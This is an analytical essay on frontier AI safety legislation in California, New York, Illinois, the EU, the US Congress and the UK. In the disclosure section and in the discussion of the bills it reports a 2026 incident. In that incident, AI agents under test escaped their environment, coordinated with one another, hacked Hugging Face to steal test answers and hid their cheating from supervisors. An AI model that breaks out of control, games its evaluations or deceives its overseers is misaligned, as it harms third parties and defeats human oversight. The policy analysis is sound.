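A trigger rule, or if-then rule, is a second way to ease the dilemma. Legislators or companies write it now, and it takes effect only if a stated condition comes true later. For example, if tests find that a model can give expert help with making a biological weapon, its developer must put much stronger security around it before using it further. People who disagree about whether AI will ever do this can still agree on what should happen if it does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness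 in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading AI companies already write such commitments for themselves, called frontier safety policies. The weak point is that a company that both writes the condition and tests whether it has come true can be lenient with itself, though disclosure at least lets outsiders see the test.

### How SB 1047 failed

California's first attempt went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have made developers of the largest models send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would also have needed to be able to switch those models off. Moses's *California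 State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) lists safety testing and yearly outside audits among the bill's requirements. Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, despite opposition from Lofgren and other California members of Congress.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Much of the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) is about which systems the bill covered, though his demand for evidence drew most of the attention afterwards. Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but faulted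 the bill for lacking an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

These objections call for different remedies. The state should collect more evidence if too little was available, and regulate by use or tested capability if computing power is a poor guide to danger. Newsom acted on the lack of evidence. That month he asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise the state on guardrails. The law he signed a year later still selects models by computing power.

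### What the California report took from history

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, after taking comments on a March draft. They neither backed nor opposed any particular bill. Their most consequential step was to widen what counts as evidence beyond harms that have already happened, to include modelling, simulations, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. On that definition, a legislature can have good evidence about a harm that has never occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

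They drew on the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet. Tobacco companies had research linking smoking to cancer while they told the public that the question was open, so the people who knew most had the strongest reason to keep quiet. Oil companies also cast doubt on global warming, although their own scientists had projected it quite accurately decades ago. That case suggests that a good simulation can be useful evidence long before anyone observes the harm. The internet's early designers built it for a small community whose members mostly trusted one another, and their security choices became very hard to undo once billions of people depended on them.

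The comparisons support independent checks more than disclosure alone. Tobacco and oil companies misled the public, so a law that relied only on their own statements would have achieved little. The internet example arguably favours binding rules early, before bad designs become hard to change. AI may also be harder to check than tobacco was. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers without help from cigarette companies, but there may be no comparable public record of what a model did during internal testing.

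Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish more about safety and testing, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that governments set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. They accepted that thresholds for coverage would be imperfect and said policymakers should be ready to change them.

### What SB 53 requires

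Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On July 9, 2025, he expanded it to follow the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and has a few duties, but most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left that for a later law.

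A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislative summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, but serious injuries count as well. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
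- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Damage does not include a fall in a company's share price or harm from information already publicly available in a similar form.

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage risks from using their models internally. They must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe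 what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Developers report other information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act also forbids retaliation against employees with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

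Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. The act caps them at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it counts as large. Damage to a company's reputation may be the stronger sanction, since violating its own published framework is also illegal.

That design also gives companies much control. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee told members that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage the risks. Developers can therefore reduce their risk of a violation by promising less. Earlier drafts were tougher in some respects. One would have required regular outside audits, and according to the committee's analysis of an earlier version, the attorney general could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation.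 Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

### New York, Illinois and a group chat

New York's legislature began with a more demanding bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the RAISE Act originally barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original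 imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced it with a text that follows California's law, often word for word, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in places than the law it copies. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations, collects a disclosure statement from each large developer naming its main owners, and charges these developers for its running costs. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

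Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the "same core regulatory template". It adds a mandatory independent audit to that template. Under the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, they see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but audits will not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

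The resemblance comes partly from legislators talking to one another. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private Signal chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", founded by the New York assembly member Alex Bores. Its nine members, including Wiener, come from seven states. They trade bill language and compare what lobbyists have told them. Bores said he and his co-sponsor dropped a section on third-party audits from the RAISE Act after it was weakened, partly because others in the chat feared a weak version would set the limit for every later bill. Illinois then passed an audit rule. None of the chat's members is a Republican, although the Illinois sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, describes her law as bipartisan.

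Pritzker also signed because the federal government had not acted. Capitol News Illinois reports that he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law and presented the states as building a national framework in their place. The similarity of the state laws makes that more plausible, since a developer can satisfy three states with nearly the same documents. It also weakens the usual complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules.

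### The European route

The European Union arrived at similar rules from the opposite direction. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by use. It would have banned a few uses, put heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model does not fit that scheme, because its maker cannot know every use in advance. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU's legislators were still working on the text, and the European Parliament added duties for such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed codes of conduct for companies instead. The compromise of December 2023 created separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

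The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American states', and the Commission can change it without a new law. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are more demanding than California's because a provider must do more than follow its own plan. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Zhang and colleagues explain that signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same obligations.

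The Code also comes closer to a set of trigger rules than any of the state laws does. Signatories must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
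| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harms |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Independent evaluation in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
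| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which cover familiar harms, by as much as 16 months, partly because the detailed technical standards they depend on were running late. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. The proposal kept the start date for the newer rules on general-purpose models, which are aimed at the most capable models. European disclosures go mostly to regulators, so legislators elsewhere can learn more from California's published documents.

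### What the disclosures have revealed

These laws played no part in bringing out the most important evidence about frontier AI in 2026. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found that intruders had broken into its servers. It stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions". KQED reports that OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. OpenAI had told them to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Around 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, in effect to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

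None of this triggered SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In the same article, Wiener says that Newsom should have kept to the original draft.

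The reason is the act's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once that risk has materialised, with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the first three did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. The obligation is meant to give the government early warning, but in most cases it starts only after people have been hurt. The EU's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, though it is less clear how it applies to a model still in internal testing.

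The formal channel has made less information public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports, but the filings are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must give legislators a yearly summary, which will be anonymous and aggregated. So in the law's first year, legislators had almost nothing from the incident system to base a vote on. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

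The published frameworks have been more useful, because outsiders can compare them with what companies do. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is right, the attorney general could sue, and the case would test whether the law binds companies in practice. Without SB 53, critics could have done little more than complain about a broken promise of this kind.

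OpenAI's own thresholds also had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said its coming Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. This was a trigger rule in operation, but OpenAI had written the rule and decided when it applied. The company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents as a reversal.

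Legislators reacted quickly to the breakouts. On September 4, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech jointly called on AI companies to form a safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them calling the behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft tougher measures, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047.

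The results came out on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's advisers now recommend that government set baseline safety standards, which would reverse SB 53's central choice to let developers set their own. They also recommend wider incident reporting and independent testing of models throughout training and deployment. The state would gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The state had meanwhile passed two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

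These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to make them effective sooner. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers.

### What RAND's experts thought would work

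Before any of these laws passed, RAND researchers asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which measures might reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results of this Delphi study, which covered 11 categories of measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts rated incentives for companies to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI last. They showed little enthusiasm overall, and grew more doubtful over the rounds that most measures were feasible. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years.

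Supporters of disclosure can fairly cite these ratings, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. They reflect how feasible and desirable each measure seemed, so a strict rule could score badly because the experts expected politicians to reject it. The panel was small, and its answers are almost two years old. About 17 months after the study ended, Illinois enacted a mandatory audit, which belongs to one of the categories rated least promising. Experts on AI policy are not necessarily good at predicting what legislatures will do, and the 2026 breakouts may have changed what some of them consider desirable.

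### Whether asking for evidence first entrenches delay

Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that evidence is never neutral. AI companies do much of the research, control access to their systems and choose what to publish. If legislators wait for proof, the industry they may regulate has a lot of influence over when that proof appears. But Casper and colleagues do not oppose laws like SB 53, and they want governments to pass many rules designed to produce evidence, including incident reporting, model registration and whistleblower protection. They object to requiring advocates to provide evidence before any regulation can begin.

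Defenders of evidence-based policy largely accept this. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it. Under the California report's broad definition of evidence, legislators also lose the easiest excuse for doing nothing, which is that a harm must happen first.

The two sides disagree less about the first law than about what follows it. Tobacco gives reason to worry that stronger rules may be slow to follow disclosure. American cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1966, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products until 2009. A disclosure law can satisfy the demand to do something, after which legislators move on. SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires the Department of Technology to review the act's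 definitions every year, but it does not require the legislature to vote on stronger rules, whatever the reports contain.

California's experience in 2026 is evidence on the other side. Less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, his advisers were recommending powers close to those he had vetoed. But the hacking of Hugging Face drove that change much more than developers' filings with the state did, and the change might have happened without the law. The published frameworks probably helped by giving critics specific promises to check.

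A legislature could guard against delay by writing the trigger for stronger requirements into the statute, for instance by requiring an independent safety test whenever a model crosses one of its developer's own danger thresholds. None of the three states has done so. A company can currently rewrite a threshold that its newest model is about to cross, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A statutory trigger would also need a warning sign that appears before the harm, and legislators who would rather ban or license the most advanced systems doubt that one will appear in time.

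## Banning or licensing the most advanced AI before harm is proved

Some legislators think government should control the most advanced AI before anyone can show that it has done great harm. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. The bill would also pause work on the most capable systems below that level. Other members of Congress have proposed mandatory government testing or a federal power to shut AI systems down, and more than a hundred British parliamentarians have asked for binding rules.

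### Why supporters would not wait for proof

Some losses cannot be undone. Congress could rewrite the law on oil spills after the *Exxon Valdez*, but after an AI catastrophe there may be nobody able to pass a better law. Supporters also doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that smaller failures would come first.

Developers' own statements support the case. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow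 it down''* (2026) quotes two employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

These statements show that some well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. A chief executive may also have commercial reasons to describe a product as frighteningly powerful. Employees who ask Congress to ban what their employer is trying to build are much less likely to have such reasons.

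### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the view that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. A well-known version, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted in 1992, applies only to cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Hardly anyone rejects this weak form of the principle, which rules out one argument for delay but leaves legislators to decide what to do. Newsom accepted much the same idea about AI in his message vetoing SB 1047.

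In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin wrote a strong form of the precautionary principle. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautions should follow even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this would require a company to show that a system is safe before building or releasing it.

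The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. A government that stops building nuclear power stations avoids a possible meltdown but may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator that demands longer drug trials protects some patients from side effects but delays the drug for others who need it. Every option carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that prohibits such risks prohibits every option. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay particular attention to dangers that are easy to picture and to losses from something new.

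One objection to banning the most advanced AI is that a ban might delay treatments that would have saved some of the roughly 60 million people who die each year. A ban might also leave the technology to a less careful government.

Defenders have answered by narrowing the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner says that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what that option secures, and could not accept some possible outcomes of the other options. The possible outcomes must also be realistic, so that people cannot invoke just any disaster they can imagine. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution not also rule it out. If a plausible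 chance of catastrophe is enough to restrict AI, a plausible chance that the restriction itself causes a catastrophe is enough to reject it.

Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, provided that regulators also count the costs and risks of the precautions. His disagreement with these defenders is therefore narrower than it first appears. For AI, much depends on whether a ban could itself lead to catastrophe. A careful version of the precautionary principle supports a ban that would at worst slow medicine and economic growth, but it gives no clear answer if the ban would let a more dangerous developer build the most advanced AI first.

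Gardiner's condition about gains is hard to meet, because someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about what faster progress could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay is worth accepting for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, but his calculation counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A legislator answering to today's voters may reasonably give more weight to the delay.

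### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system meets the definition if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

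The first test makes a disputed scientific idea sound measurable, but a regulator would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with, what counts as a domain, and how many domains make "most". Current models beat most people at many written tasks and do worse at others, so the result could depend on which tasks are chosen. Small changes in wording can shift AI forecasts by decades, and a court would face a similar problem.

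The sponsors seem to have noticed some of this. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. That wording might have applied to models already on sale. According to reports, the introduced bill covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains, which is a higher bar.

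A regulator could not safely test the second part of the definition directly, because fully demonstrating the ability would mean causing the catastrophe. The regulator would have to infer the ability from smaller signs, which the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

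These characteristics are easier to test for, but AI systems already show some of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A regulator could reasonably call that deception. A test for uplift needs a baseline, because a good textbook also helps a weapon designer a little. Self-modification could mean anything from an AI agent editing its own notes to a model retraining itself.

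Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to a system with a precursor characteristic. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, which Casar highlighted to reporters. Stan reads the sponsors' section-by-section summary as listing self-modification among the warning signs to watch for. According to Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and only superintelligence would be destroyed. A duty to remove the capability seems workable, although developers do not yet know how to remove deception reliably. A ban could cover several models that people use today.

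### The pause and the licence

The bill's pause has a much simpler test. The pause applies to advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator could use the developer's computing records to check whether a model meets this threshold. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at about this scale by mid-2025, so the pause would reach well beyond two or three leading laboratories. It would also miss a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous, an objection Newsom raised to the threshold in SB 1047.

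The pause would start immediately and end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This would give the president a lot of influence over the pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because opponents held up the appointment. A president who disliked AI could similarly extend the pause for years by delaying appointments, while one who liked it could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules.

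After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release. This licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread group wanted. Casar defended it by saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own view of risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He overstated the point, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. Medicines are a better comparison. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety evidence, which spared most American families the birth defects it caused elsewhere.

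Drug regulators, however, can ask for a trial that measures a known outcome in a known group of patients. Nobody has an equivalent trial to test whether an AI system will stay under control. The bill would leave that problem to the department and an expert advisory board. Delegating it makes sense if the science is moving quickly, but Congress would be voting for an approval test that does not yet exist. The department might approve systems on weak evidence or, fearing blame, approve almost nothing.

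Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. Severe penalties make the vague definitions a bigger problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, as the Supreme Court did with part of a federal sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A researcher starting a training run may not know whether the result will beat humans in most domains. A prosecutor could apply the computing threshold much more easily.

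The most common practical objection is that a pause would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10^25 operations to train, so a similar system could go ahead. But general models increasingly help with research too, and a pause would stop companies from training better ones. More benefits would be lost with each year that the department took to write its rules.

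### A power to switch systems off

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that would let AI development continue. Moran said AI is going to keep advancing "and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, or shut it down completely.

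The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, which would keep the law from being tied to outdated numbers. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. If the secretary decided that one had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the government could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.

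A covered incident can occur without anyone getting hurt. Interference with a lawful shutdown order would count, as would concealment of an action from a monitoring system or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage would also count. The bill would therefore work as a trigger rule with a warning sign that can come before the harm. California's reporting rules mostly lack such a sign.

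A regulator could apply much of this to a real model, because a company's logs may show that the model hid an action or resisted shutdown. The loss-of-control test is looser and would give the secretary a great deal of discretion, since a customer-service chatbot that ignores an instruction might be pursuing an unintended goal. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. An appeals court could review the order later. When writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, which would matter if hospitals or power companies come to depend on a model.

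The bill may not cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke out. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. The bill also seems to cover only technology that a company offers to outsiders, so it may not cover a model used only internally.

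The bill's date may explain this. Its text is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so Lieu and Moran appear to have had a draft ready when the disclosure drew attention to the issue. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) later used the attack to argue for a kill switch before disaster strikes, though his own bill might not clearly have covered the attack.

TechTarget also reports that developers may find a kill switch hard to implement. A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded or stolen. A system that had escaped its developer's control would be the hardest to switch off, and the bill provides little beyond an order to the developer.

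### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing for a vote a year later. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

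This resembles a licence, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets no standard that a system must pass. A developer that takes part and supplies what the department asks for could release its system even if the tests go badly. The department would give the company a report on the risks, and would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is therefore closer to the disclosure laws than to a ban, though the government would see the evidence directly.

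The bill defines superintelligence more tightly than the Sanders–Casar bill does. A system qualifies only if it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human performance across most domains, and is potentially able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" leave much room for legal dispute, but no penalty depends on them. The department would use the definition to advise Congress on how close AI was to superintelligence and on options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

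Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That would be unworkable in a criminal statute, but in a testing programme it only means that officials collect more data than they need. Drafters can use vaguer terms when meeting them has few consequences, but Sanders and Casar attach the heaviest penalties to the definition that is hardest to apply.

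| | Sanders–Casar | Lieu–Moran | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations for the pause, and human-level tests for the ban | $100 million of computing power and $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations |
| What leads to a restriction | Crossing the threshold, or reaching superintelligence | An incident such as resisting shutdown | Failing to take part in testing |
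| Who would enforce it | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Energy |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution of companies | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day |
| Duration | Permanent ban, with a pause until rules exist | No end date | Seven years unless renewed |

### The campaign in the UK Parliament

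In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI has collected signatures from members of both houses of Parliament for a statement on superintelligent AI. The signatories say it would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, and they include the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not published a bill by that month.

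The statement contains no threshold or definition, which helps explain why politicians from different parties could sign it. A member who wants a ban and one who wants compulsory testing can both support "binding regulation", but they would have to resolve that disagreement before a regulator could apply any rule to a real model. Some politicians have gone further. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the UK and the US that seek to ban superintelligence. Such a bill has little chance of passing without the government's support.

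Britain has one practical advantage in that its government's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, mostly through voluntary arrangements with companies. A law could make that access compulsory and give the regulator experienced staff from the first day, whereas regulators under the American bills would have to build up or borrow such staff. The institute's tests of hacking and biological knowledge could support a rule about specific dangerous capabilities much more easily than a rule about superintelligence.

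### What one country can do alone

A British ban would not bind companies in California, and an American one would not bind companies in China. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry have opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement for this reason. Several leading developers take a similar position. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

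Such conditional promises are easy to make while nobody else has agreed, but they suggest that part of the industry would accept a coordinated slowdown. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. Their domestic pause would not depend on those agreements. If no other country joined, the time gained would roughly equal American companies' lead over foreign competitors, and possibly less, since engineers and money can move abroad.

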